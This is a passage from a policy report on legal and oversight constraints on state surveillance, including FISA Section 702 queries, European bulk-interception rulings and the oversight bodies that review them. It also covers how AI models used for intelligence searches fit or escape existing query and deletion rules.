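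The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states had kept under their own control, and that a private company does not come within it merely by selling a service to foreign governments. Respect for foreign states did not protect the company either. The judges also read "monitoring" broadly to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for later use. They sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, so the ruling did not itself make Clearview pay or delete anything.

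EU regulators have fined Clearview about €96 million but have not been able to make it comply. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. No regulator is known to have collected any of the money. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers there. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could be held to account if they travel to Europe.

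Regulators had more success with police forces, which can't leave their jurisdiction. Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. That September, Finland's regulator reprimanded its police and told them to ask Clearview to delete the pictures officers had uploaded. Canada's privacy commissioner went further in 2021 and concluded that police may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police disagreed, but Clearview had already left the Canadian market.

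| Action | Paid | Deleted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines and orders against Clearview | Nothing known | No general deletion known | No EU customers, by its own account |
| UK fine and order, 2022 | Nothing, pending the appeal | Nothing, pending the appeal | No UK customers since before the fine |
| Illinois settlement, 2022 | Legal costs only | No general deletion | Most private sales nationwide; all sales in Illinois until 2027 |
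| US class action, 2025 | A stake in the company, not cash | No general deletion | Nothing |
| Sweden and Finland, against police | Fine in Sweden, none in Finland | Police told to seek deletion of uploaded data | Police use of Clearview |

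## Approval by a court or commission before surveillance begins

Prior authorisation means that a court or independent body must approve surveillance before it starts. The FBI generally needs a judge's approval to tap someone's phone, but not to buy a record of their movements. How much prior authorisation protects people depends largely on what the government must show the court.

When the government asks a judge to approve a surveillance programme, the judge sees only the rules officials will use to pick targets, rather than the specific target and evidence presented for a single wiretap. Officials may also search the stored messages later for someone they never targeted, and the law may require separate approval for that search, known as a query.

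In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of 11 federal judges who mostly sit in secret, approves both individual wiretaps and surveillance programmes. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025. The main programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, had 349,823 targets, and no judge considered any of them individually. The court's published rulings on Section 702 cover the collection, storage and searching of messages, sometimes with automated tools, but none of them addresses large language models.

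### Section 702 step by step

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The process has five steps:

1. Certification. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence tell the court what kinds of foreign intelligence they want, for example about terrorism. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling data and running queries. The court checks these against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and looks at how well the agencies followed the last set.
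2. Targeting. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) picks a foreigner's phone number or email address. The analyst must explain in writing why the user is probably abroad and likely to have the intelligence sought. Justice Department lawyers review the choice afterwards.
3. Storage. The agencies keep what the companies hand over, including the target's conversations with Americans.
4. Queries. Staff search the stored material, and extra rules apply if the search term identifies an American.
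5. Reporting. Analysts write reports, normally replacing Americans' names with a label such as "USP1".

Suppose a woman in Ohio emails a cousin in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted. Nobody suspects her, but the government stores her emails to the cousin. An FBI agent who searches for her address could then read them without a warrant. The FBI held data from only about 3% of the targets in 2025, because it receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations.

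Analysts choose each foreigner targeted under Section 702, so for foreigners it is accurate to say, as ODNI stresses, that the law does not permit bulk collection. But the database also holds messages from Americans whom no one chose as targets, and software that searched all of those messages for people of interest would fit the earlier definition of mass surveillance.

### What the FBI searched for

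In the year to November 2021, the FBI ran almost 3 million queries about Americans, many of them connected to attempted hacking of US infrastructure. Later counts from ODNI and the government's factsheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* are far lower.

| Year to November | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Many of the older searches broke the rules. The encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. Agents had looked for Black Lives Matter protesters and people at the Capitol riot. They had also searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026). The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

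The FBI then changed its systems so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which many had searched by default. In April 2024 Congress wrote most of the FBI's new procedures into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Agents must now record the facts that justify a query about an American and get approval from a lawyer or supervisor, and the Justice Department must audit every such query. The Act also bans queries meant only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for litigation.

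Compliance also appeared to improve. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) compares successive Justice Department reviews. In the reviews the court summarised in April 2024, 4.2% of queries failed the legal standard. The figure was 0.9% by March 2025 and 0.66% (31 of 4,732) in the new audits.

The same opinion gives a reason to distrust these numbers. An FBI system had a filter that let agents pick a case, see a list of everyone who had been in touch with the target, and click on a name to read that person's messages. The FBI hadn't treated these clicks as queries. The Justice Department decided they were queries, but it had no historical data to check whether they had been lawful. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. Nobody knows how many of these searches about Americans are missing from the 2024 count, and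 the error rates cover only searches that agents recorded.

The problem seems to have continued. In March 2026 the court renewed the programme in an opinion that is still secret. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI, NSA and CIA had been using a similar tool. If so, the 2025 counts are also incomplete.

The FBI told Congress that 28% of its queries returned any data in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). About 2,100 searches found data in each year, so the whole increase consisted of searches that found nothing. More worryingly, Wyden (2026) told the Senate in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA* that "sensitive" queries, a category that can include politicians and journalists, more than tripled in the first year of the second Trump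 administration. The FBI has not explained the rise in sensitive queries.

A 94% fall in three years would clearly be a constraint if the counts were complete. The opt-in rule almost certainly stopped a great many careless searches, but it is impossible to tell from the public record how much of the remaining fall came from agents moving to tools whose searches were not counted.

### Whether each query needs a warrant

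The surveillance court reviews whether the programme as a whole is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, counting the query rules among its safeguards, and does not require a warrant for each query. A federal trial court in New York disagreed in a terrorism case, holding that searching the stored communications for an American is a separate search that needs a warrant, even if the original interception was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* analyses that ruling, which is now on appeal. In 2024, a House amendment that would have required a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie.

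The agencies regard a query as a basic step in reading data they already lawfully hold. They add that a search may protect the person named, for example by showing that foreign hackers are attacking her company or that she shares a name with a suspect. An agent could hardly show probable cause against the victim of a hack. This is a good argument for exceptions for victims and emergencies. It is a much weaker argument for searching for a suspect without a warrant, since the agent would have needed one to read the Ohio woman's email if the investigation had started with her.

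### When a prompt is a query

The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve stored communications of or concerning Americans. The extra rules apply when a term is reasonably likely to identify a specific American. Both definitions fit an agent typing into a search box better than they fit a language model.

| What happens | Is it a query? | Do the extra rules for Americans apply? |
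|---|---|---|
| An agent searches for the Ohio woman's email address | Yes | Yes |
| An agent asks a model to summarise what she wrote about her travels | Almost certainly | Yes, because the request names her |
| An agent asks which people in the store seem to be planning a protest | Probably, since software uses the request to retrieve messages | Probably not, since it names nobody |
| A model labels every message by topic and mood as it arrives | Unclear, since nobody has entered a term | Probably not |
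| A model sorts the results of an earlier, lawful search | Often not, under the FBI's rules | No further approval |

The third row is the main difficulty. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a model searches by meaning, so it can find someone organising a protest even if her messages never use the word "protest". The agent can find a particular American without entering her name, and no record shows that anyone was looking for her. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, predicts that agents will choose the tool that requires less paperwork.

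Some rules would still apply. Every query, whether or not it concerns an American, must have a foreign intelligence purpose and a specific factual basis, and must be tailored to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. A request to read the whole store for likely protesters should fail the tailoring requirement. But there would be no written justification, lawyer's approval or audit, which are the safeguards that let someone else notice a bad query.

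The dispute over the filter also supports the argument that prompts count as queries. If clicking on a name in a list is a query, a model that writes its own searches is presumably running queries too. An agency could have the software pause for approval before running any search it has written that would identify an American. That would cover searches by name but not a model that reads everything without searching.

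No agency appears to have stated a public position on prompts, and if the surveillance court has considered AI, its analysis is classified, according to Just Security. The nearest public statements concern simpler tools:

- The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2025) exclude from the word "query" sorting the results of an earlier search by attributes such as date. They also exclude examining messages, including by technical means, in order to apply the minimisation rules.
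- An NSA system automatically searches Section 702 data for identifiers that the agency is tracking under a separate, broader power. The government told the court that suspending this would "significantly degrade" the NSA's work and that the searches met the standard. The court was not convinced and demanded more information.
- The intelligence community issued interim guidance on large AI models in 2024. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, explains one problem it addressed, which was that an agency buying a commercial model might arguably have "collected" all the personal data in its training material.

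Wyden also asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information about Americans collected through this kind of surveillance, and none denied that they could.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of an automated step should depend first on human observability rather than on search terms. This seems to mean that software could process the Ohio woman's emails freely until a person was able to see the result. The approach has some appeal, since a model that reads a million messages and shows an analyst three may expose fewer Americans to human eyes than a crude keyword search. But the agency chooses what the model looks for. If it looks for critics of the government, the list it produces is itself harmful, and the model has already searched everyone's messages by the time an analyst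 sees the list.

### Deleting messages that software has read

Minimisation rules limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. The FBI must generally delete unreviewed messages within five years of the certification's expiry, but it can keep reviewed ones for longer, and foreign intelligence indefinitely. If a model reads every message on arrival and that counts as review, the five-year deadline would apply to almost none of them.

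The FBI has already had this problem with much simpler software. Its automated alerts marked stored items, and one of them marked items that seemed empty. Its deletion system could treat any marked item as reviewed. The FBI turned off the alert for empty items in October 2024, but it cannot tell which markings came from software, so it does not know what it kept too long. The court was not very troubled, because items marked as empty probably held little.

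A separate coding error kept about 72 million items past their deletion date, some from Section 702 and some from ordinary wiretaps. FBI staff opened about 130,000 of them, and the bureau shared information from them 193 times before purging the rest.

Deleting an email may not be enough once a model has used it, because summaries, search indexes and contact lists made from the email can remain. In 2025 the agencies were still working out how to find recalled information in systems other than their main report archives. The problem would be harder if a model had been trained on the emails, because nobody can reliably remove one email's influence from a model's weights. It is not publicly known whether any agency has trained a model this way.

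Just Security raises a more mundane risk. Agencies are allowed to keep data longer if a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, and the official might sign them without much thought. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful because they expect a model to find something in them later.

Masking names in reports has a similar weakness. To learn the name behind a label such as "USP1", an official has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and the agency logs the request. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities this way in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, mostly because of a single report on foreign cyberattacks. A model could instead guess the name from the surrounding details, without any request to the agency. Models often guessed names correctly in Wen and Li's tests, though an intelligence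 report may contain much less detail than a long interview.

### Surveillance with no court at all

The NSA has broader power under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order governs most American spying abroad, and no court approves the collection, the targets or the queries. Unlike Section 702, it allows bulk collection. Through its SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

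The agencies write their own rules for Americans' data from these sources, with the attorney general's approval. Just Security reports that the FBI has no specific rules for querying this data, only a general requirement that its activities serve a valid purpose and comply with the law. Whether a prompt counts as a query therefore matters less here, because even an ordinary search by name triggers few of the Section 702 protections. The public also knows less about it, since no regular statistics or court opinions are published. A model used on this data could reach far more people, with less chance of anyone outside the executive branch finding out.

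### The expiry clause

Section 702 expires every few years unless Congress renews it, which has been one of the more productive checks on the programme. The January 2018 renewal required the agencies to adopt query rules that the court must review, and the 2024 renewal added the approval and audit requirements. The 2024 Act also expanded the programme, for example by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

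Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, after disagreements over reform and over a nomination to an intelligence post. Collection has continued because the law allows it under a certification already in force, and the court approved one on 17 March that runs until March 2027. Companies must still hand over data. The lapse is therefore not a constraint under the strict test, though it may become one if Congress has not acted by spring 2027.

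The government wants the law back before then. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. As of 18 November nobody had decided whether the bill would include it. Sledge identifies Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner as the senior Democrats behind the push. Opponents would rather wait for the new Congress, whose Democratic majority is more likely to demand reforms.

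Members of Congress may have to vote without knowing what the court found in March. Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for its release by 15 May, but the administration refused. The government's 180-day legal deadline to declassify it passed on 13 September, and on 24 November EPIC, a Washington privacy group, sued for the opinion. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the intelligence director's office agreed in October to handle EPIC's request quickly and then stopped replying.

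A common argument for some secrecy is that an opinion about search tools may reveal how they work. But within six months the government published the court's 2025 opinion, which described the FBI's filter in some detail with the filter's name blacked out.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

Europe's standards for bulk interception come mainly from two judgments that the European Court of Human Rights gave on 25 May 2021, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Both concerned the tapping of cables and the filtering of what passed through them, not AI. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but held that they need "end-to-end safeguards". National law must clearly define:

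- the grounds for authorising bulk interception
- the circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications
- the procedure for authorisation
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using material
- the precautions for sharing it
- the limits on how long interception and storage last, and when material must be destroyed
- supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches
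- independent review after the fact

A body independent of the government, not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the outset. The judges accepted that agencies can't list every selector, such as a phone number or email address, in advance, but the application must at least state the types of selector. Any selector linked to an identifiable person needs prior approval within the agency.

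Britain's old system failed on all of these points, since a minister issued the warrants, the applications did not describe the selectors, and nobody had to approve selectors tied to individuals. Sweden also lost its case, although a court already approved interception in advance. Swedish law lacked a clear rule on destroying some material, did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sharing data with foreign partners, and did not provide adequate review afterwards.

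An agency might replace its list of selectors with a model that reads everything on a cable and picks out messages that seem to be about sabotage. The authorising body could still approve the purpose, the cables and perhaps a description of what the model should look for, in place of the types of selector. The rule on identifiable people would work less well, because the model might pick out a particular person without anyone having entered a selector linked to her, and the American query rules have the same gap.

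The court's reasoning also assumed that the intrusion grows at each stage. It treated filtering that discards most messages unread as a fairly minor interference, and considered the need for safeguards greatest when an analyst examines what remains. Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can infer the politics or health of everyone whose messages pass through the cable before an analyst reads any of them. A claimant could argue that automated selection of this kind needs the safeguards the court reserved for human examination. A government could answer that a model that keeps no record of the messages it rejects leaves their senders no worse off than a filter does, but an inspector would have to verify that it keeps no record.

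### Britain, the Netherlands and Germany

| Body | Members | What it approves beforehand | What it mostly leaves to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for Section 702 | Federal judges | Yearly certifications and rules | Targets and queries |
| UK judicial commissioners | Serving or former senior judges | Each warrant a minister issues, including bulk warrants | Individual selectors |
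| Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) | Three members, at least two of them former judges | A minister's permission to use the most intrusive powers | Day-to-day analysis |
| German Independent Control Council | Six former federal judges, for its court-like work | Each strategic interception order, and some targeting of protected groups | Most search terms |

Britain had replaced its old system before the Strasbourg ruling. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and then a judicial commissioner must both approve a warrant. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which means checking the minister's decision rather than making a new one. Bulk interception warrants last six months. To select the content of messages by someone known to be in Britain, an agency normally needs a further, targeted warrant. This rule applies when the selection criteria refer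 to that individual, so an AI prompt about a topic could avoid it. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. A commissioner can now approve a whole category of these datasets, and the agency need not return to the commissioner for each one.

The Dutch board can block an operation because its decisions bind the minister. The intelligence services complained that this was too rigid for work against foreign hackers, who change servers quickly. A temporary law in force since July 2024 moved part of the checking in such cases to the regulator that supervises operations while they run, and gave the government a right of appeal. There is a sensible argument for moving the checks, since a board can't foresee where an attacker will go next, but the law also shows that a government can respond to strict oversight by changing the rules.

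Germany's council exists because of a May 2020 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad and that independent judges or a similar body had to oversee its interception. Parliament created the council, which began work in 2022, and limited strategic interception to 30% of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. The ruling narrowed the service's programme in law, because the programme continued under tighter rules that are still in force. But the 30% ceiling is so high that it can hardly limit how much an AI model could process in practice.

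### Reading a low refusal rate

Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down 11 of roughly 33,900 applications for individual orders, or about one in 3,000. Critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp.

The court's defenders read the same figure as a sign that the process works. Government lawyers drop weak cases because they do not want to lose, and the court's staff tell them about problems before a judge rules. In 2013 the presiding judge reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions. Approval statistics do not distinguish applications approved after substantial revision from those approved with little review.

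Two refusals in 2025 support the more favourable reading. In January the court rejected an FBI wiretap request because the evidence did not show that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts in the request. In February it refused a new Section 702 certification on drug trafficking because the rules did not make clear that information about Americans had to be necessary for fighting the trade, rather than just related to it. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification seven weeks later. The programme still grew, but with better protection for Americans than the agencies had proposed.

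The record on FBI queries supports the critics. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, in an opinion published the following year (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2019). The government appealed and lost on the duty to record searches about Americans. The FBI then ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, and the court kept renewing the programme. EFF (2023) accuses the court of giving the FBI endless second chances. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that in too many cases the judges still hear only from the government. In the 2025 renewal the court appointed outside lawyers to comment, and they agreed that the procedures were lawful under its precedents.

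The two readings probably apply to different kinds of cases. A judge can readily refuse a single wiretap because the government loses only one target. Refusing a yearly certification could shut down collection on hundreds of thousands of targets, and judges reluctant to do that have ordered more reports instead. The court can limit a programme without ending it, but in March 2025 it approved the NSA's certification while the agency's automated searches were still unexplained.

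## Inspection by oversight bodies after the fact

The surveillance court learned of the FBI's filter and the NSA's automated searches largely from the government's own lawyers. Oversight bodies provide a second source of information by inspecting past surveillance to check whether the agency followed its warrants and the law. Most published findings concern how agencies store and search data, and only a few deal with algorithms or AI.

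### Four things an inspector needs

An inspection accomplishes little unless the inspectors can access the agency's systems, have technical staff who understand those systems, can give binding orders, and don't depend on the agency or its political superiors for their jobs.

An intelligence agency might use a language model to read intercepted messages and list people who may be planning sabotage. Inspectors with access to the system can read the instructions staff gave the model and the lists it returned, but without access they have to rely on the agency's description. Technical staff can also test the model with invented messages, for example from a trade unionist planning a lawful strike, to see whether it flags her. If it does, inspectors with binding powers can make the agency delete the list, while others can only recommend this.

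Access also affects how much misconduct inspectors can find. Suppose staff ran 10,000 searches last year, and 20 of them were for politicians or former partners. An inspector who checks 300 searches picked at random is more likely than not to miss all 20. An inspector who can run software over the whole log could find every search for a serving politician within an afternoon. AI could therefore help inspectors too, if they can use it on the agency's records.

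### MI5's storage of intercepted data

In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, heads the judicial commissioners who approve warrants and also employs inspectors who visit the agencies and police forces. Officials must by law give them the information and access to systems they need, and a panel of outside technologists advises them. The Commissioner has no general power to order an agency to delete data after an inspection, but the judicial commissioners can refuse the next warrant. The drawback is that the office inspects some surveillance that it approved itself.

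The Commissioner's annual reports describe errors and their causes. Some of the most harmful errors have been simple, such as a mistyped internet address that sent police to an innocent person's home. The Commissioner must tell victims about a serious error if doing so is in the public interest. An error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of someone's human rights is not enough by itself. If a model wrongly labelled a woman an extremist and nobody acted on the label, she would probably never hear about it.

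The most important British case concerned data storage, not AI. From late 2014, MI5 kept intercepted material on computer systems without proper controls on who could copy it or when staff had to delete it. Inspectors visited MI5 during those years but learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it in early 2019, well after its managers knew of the risk. Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, found that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and put the agency in what he called "special measures". He allowed new warrants on condition that MI5 fixed the system.

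Privacy International and Liberty, a civil rights group, took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In January 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019 because of very serious failings at a senior level. It also found that, from December 2016, the Home Office had approved warrants without making adequate enquiries into signs that something was wrong. But the tribunal declined to quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete anything.

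The outcome partly meets the strict test for a constraint. MI5 had to tighten its handling of the data, mainly because the Commissioner could withhold warrants. The tribunal's ruling four years later changed little. The case also shows that a legal right of access is of limited use to inspectors who don't know which system to look at. Finding the right one may get harder as systems multiply. Privacy International, citing the Financial Times, notes that the government contracted with Amazon Web Services in 2021 to host the intelligence agencies' data.

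The group concludes that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". But it can judge only from outside, and the Commissioner's inspectors may have set limits that the public can't see. In 2023 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, suggested judging whether automated analysis is proportionate by factors including the datasets, the tool's design and how far people check its results.

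### Reviewers in the Netherlands, France and Canada

The Dutch intelligence regulator, the CTIVD, has gone further than the British one. Dutch law requires the intelligence services to assess data for relevance within a fixed period and destroy what is irrelevant. The services avoided this requirement by declaring entire bulk datasets relevant. In 2020 the CTIVD found this unlawful, but ministers disagreed and issued a regulation that let the services keep storing the data.

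The CTIVD's complaints division can issue binding decisions. In June 2022 it upheld a complaint from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets that mostly contained data on people of no interest to them. The temporary law of 2024 has since allowed the services to keep bulk datasets for longer through renewable extensions.

In February 2022 the CTIVD also reported on automated software that Dutch agents use to search open sources, which can include social media and leaked databases. It concluded that the law's general permission to consult public information did not provide adequate safeguards for such software. These tools can compile a profile of a person in seconds from information that an officer would need days to find by hand.

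In France the CNCTR, a commission of parliamentarians, senior judges and a telecoms expert, reviews requests for surveillance beforehand and inspects the results. It is the reviewer with the most direct experience of algorithms, because it oversees the automated traffic analysis that the EU's Court of Justice examined in 2020. The process works in two stages:

1. The Prime Minister authorises an algorithm after the commission has examined its design and the kinds of data it uses. The software looks for patterns without identifying anyone.
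2. If it raises an alert, the Prime Minister can authorise the agency to identify the person concerned, again after the commission has given its opinion.

The first algorithm started in 2017, and three were running at the end of 2019. In 2024 parliament extended the technique to foreign interference on a trial basis. The commission reports how many algorithms there are but not what they look for. Its main statistic, the 24,209 people French agencies watched in 2023, leaves out most of the people whose traffic the algorithms scan.

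The commission cannot order an agency to delete data, but it can take the government to the Council of State, which can order the deletion. It has complained for several years that, from its own offices, it can't consult much of the data that agencies obtain by hacking computers. It also has no power to examine what French agencies receive from foreign agencies.

In Canada, a report with no legal force led to a court ruling. From 2006, while watching suspects, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) also collected data about the communications of people who were not suspected of anything. It kept this data and analysed it at a special centre. The Federal Court, which had approved the warrants, learned of the centre from a report by the committee that then reviewed CSIS. In 2016 the court ruled that storing the data was illegal and criticised CSIS for not informing it.

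CSIS stopped analysing the data, but in 2019 parliament passed a law allowing it to keep datasets under certain conditions, including a judge's approval for those mainly about Canadians. So the ruling constrained CSIS for a few years and then became the basis for regulating the practice.

The same 2019 law created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. It can see almost everything except cabinet secrets, but it can only make recommendations. When the agency reviewed how CSIS was applying the dataset rules, it found that CSIS had kept information it should not have, and recommended destroying it.

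Canada's border agency automatically selects air passengers for further checks by comparing their details with scenarios, which are sets of characteristics that it associates with a threat such as drug smuggling. A 2022 review by the oversight body found that the agency could not always document why a characteristic belonged in a scenario, which left a risk of discrimination. An inspector can question a scenario's written criteria one by one, but a machine-learning model trained on past arrests would not provide such a list. Early in 2026 the oversight body told ministers that it was studying how the country's security agencies use and govern AI.

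### Europol's unsorted data

The clearest case of a regulator that gave a binding order and lost involves Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol analyses data that national police forces send it. Until 2022 its founding regulation let it process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses.

Police had begun sending Europol whole phones, servers and message archives. A drug dealer's phone also contains information about people such as his dentist and his daughter's football coach, and Europol can't tell who is who until it has gone through the contents. By 2022, according to the Guardian, Europol held at least four petabytes (four million gigabytes) of data.

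The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, opened an inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and formally admonished the agency in September 2020. Europol introduced some safeguards but refused to set a firm time limit for sorting its data. The supervisor then ordered Europol to sort each new dataset within six months and erase data on anyone without an established link to crime. The order, announced on 10 January 2022, gave Europol a year to deal with the data it already held.

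The European Commission and national governments objected that investigations into organised crime often take longer than six months, and that small police forces depend on Europol because they can't analyse that much data themselves. The objection has some merit, since erasing a phone's contents too early could destroy evidence. However, the supervisor still allowed Europol to help. It had asked for a deadline, and Europol had had more than a year to propose one.

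Parliament and the Council had been working on a new Europol regulation since before the order, and it came into force on 28 June 2022, six months before the deadline for deletion. It changed the position in three ways:

- Europol can take up to 18 months to sort new data, and can extend this to three years.
- National authorities could ask Europol to go on using data that it already held, including data the supervisor had told it to erase.
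- Europol can use people's data in research projects to develop and train algorithms.

Under the new rules, the contents of a seized phone could help train a model that police across Europe use, though the regulation requires safeguards such as a risk assessment and a separate, protected environment.

In September 2022 the supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on old data, arguing that legislators must not "move the goalposts" after a regulator has ruled. The court dismissed the case in September 2023 without considering that argument, because it found that the provisions did not directly affect the supervisor's legal position. The supervisor appealed to the Court of Justice.

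The order therefore did not constrain Europol. Europol now has a time limit that it previously lacked, but the limit is up to six times as long as the supervisor thought acceptable. The supervisor had access, expertise, independence and the power to give orders, but it could not stop lawmakers from changing the law it was enforcing.

### What the American privacy board changed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the US government's counterterrorism programmes and publishes reports, but it cannot give orders. It was created on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, and in 2007 Congress made it an independent agency with five members, no more than three from the same party.

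The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had its greatest success with the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those linked to particular numbers.

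In February 2020 the board reported that this narrower programme had cost $100 million over four years and given the FBI new information twice. The NSA had already shut it down, and Congress let the legal power to run it lapse that March. This case meets the test of a constraint, though the board shares the credit with Snowden and an appeals court that ruled against the original programme in May 2015.

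The board had less influence on Section 702. In September 2023 its majority recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, with two members dissenting. Congress renewed the law the following April without adopting the recommendation.

### The removal of its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members for a quorum and has fallen short more than once. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described staff preparing to work without a quorum at the start of the first Trump administration. That shortage came mostly from unfilled vacancies, whereas the one in 2025 came from dismissals.

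On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House emailed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the White House dismissed them. It also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit that followed. That left one member, Beth Williams, who had been a Justice Department official during Trump's first term. Trump himself had nominated LeBlanc and Felten in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

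The Act that governs the board calls it independent but doesn't specify when a president may dismiss a member. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred from the board's purpose that the president needs cause to dismiss a member, and ordered the government to reinstate both men. An appeals panel suspended that order in July. The D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that an order wrongly shielding officials from the president severs "a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". It rejected the argument that the loss of the quorum justified keeping the order in force, because the Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument about the labour relations board.

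The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports.

LeBlanc and Felten's best remaining argument is probably that their board can only investigate and advise, so it arguably has no substantial executive power. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld two other dismissals because the officials did exercise such power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The government can answer that the *Slaughter* ruling is broad, and that Congress never wrote any protection against removal into this board's law.

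The case was still before the appeals court in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. Even if they win, LeBlanc and Felten may have little or no time left in their terms.

### A report by the one remaining member's staff

PCLOB has continued to publish. On 2 April 2026, when Congress was about to vote on renewing Section 702, it issued its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which is labelled a staff report and lists Williams as the only member. The report found that the 2024 reforms were working. It also put the agencies' compliance with targeting rules above 99.8%, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026).

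That percentage is reassuring about how foreigners are chosen as targets, but it doesn't measure searches for Americans, the main subject of the dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, said the report made a strong case for renewal and noted its evidence on the value of those searches. Senator Wyden told colleagues not to fall for the report. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called it "a solo publication". Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports a board spokesperson's reply that staff reports follow rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

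The staff still criticise agencies. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, a later report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats found that the process "lacks rigor and clarity" and has little effect on where the bureau spends its resources. But a reader can't tell what a second or third member would have added, whereas in 2023 Congress could weigh the published views of both the majority and the two dissenters.

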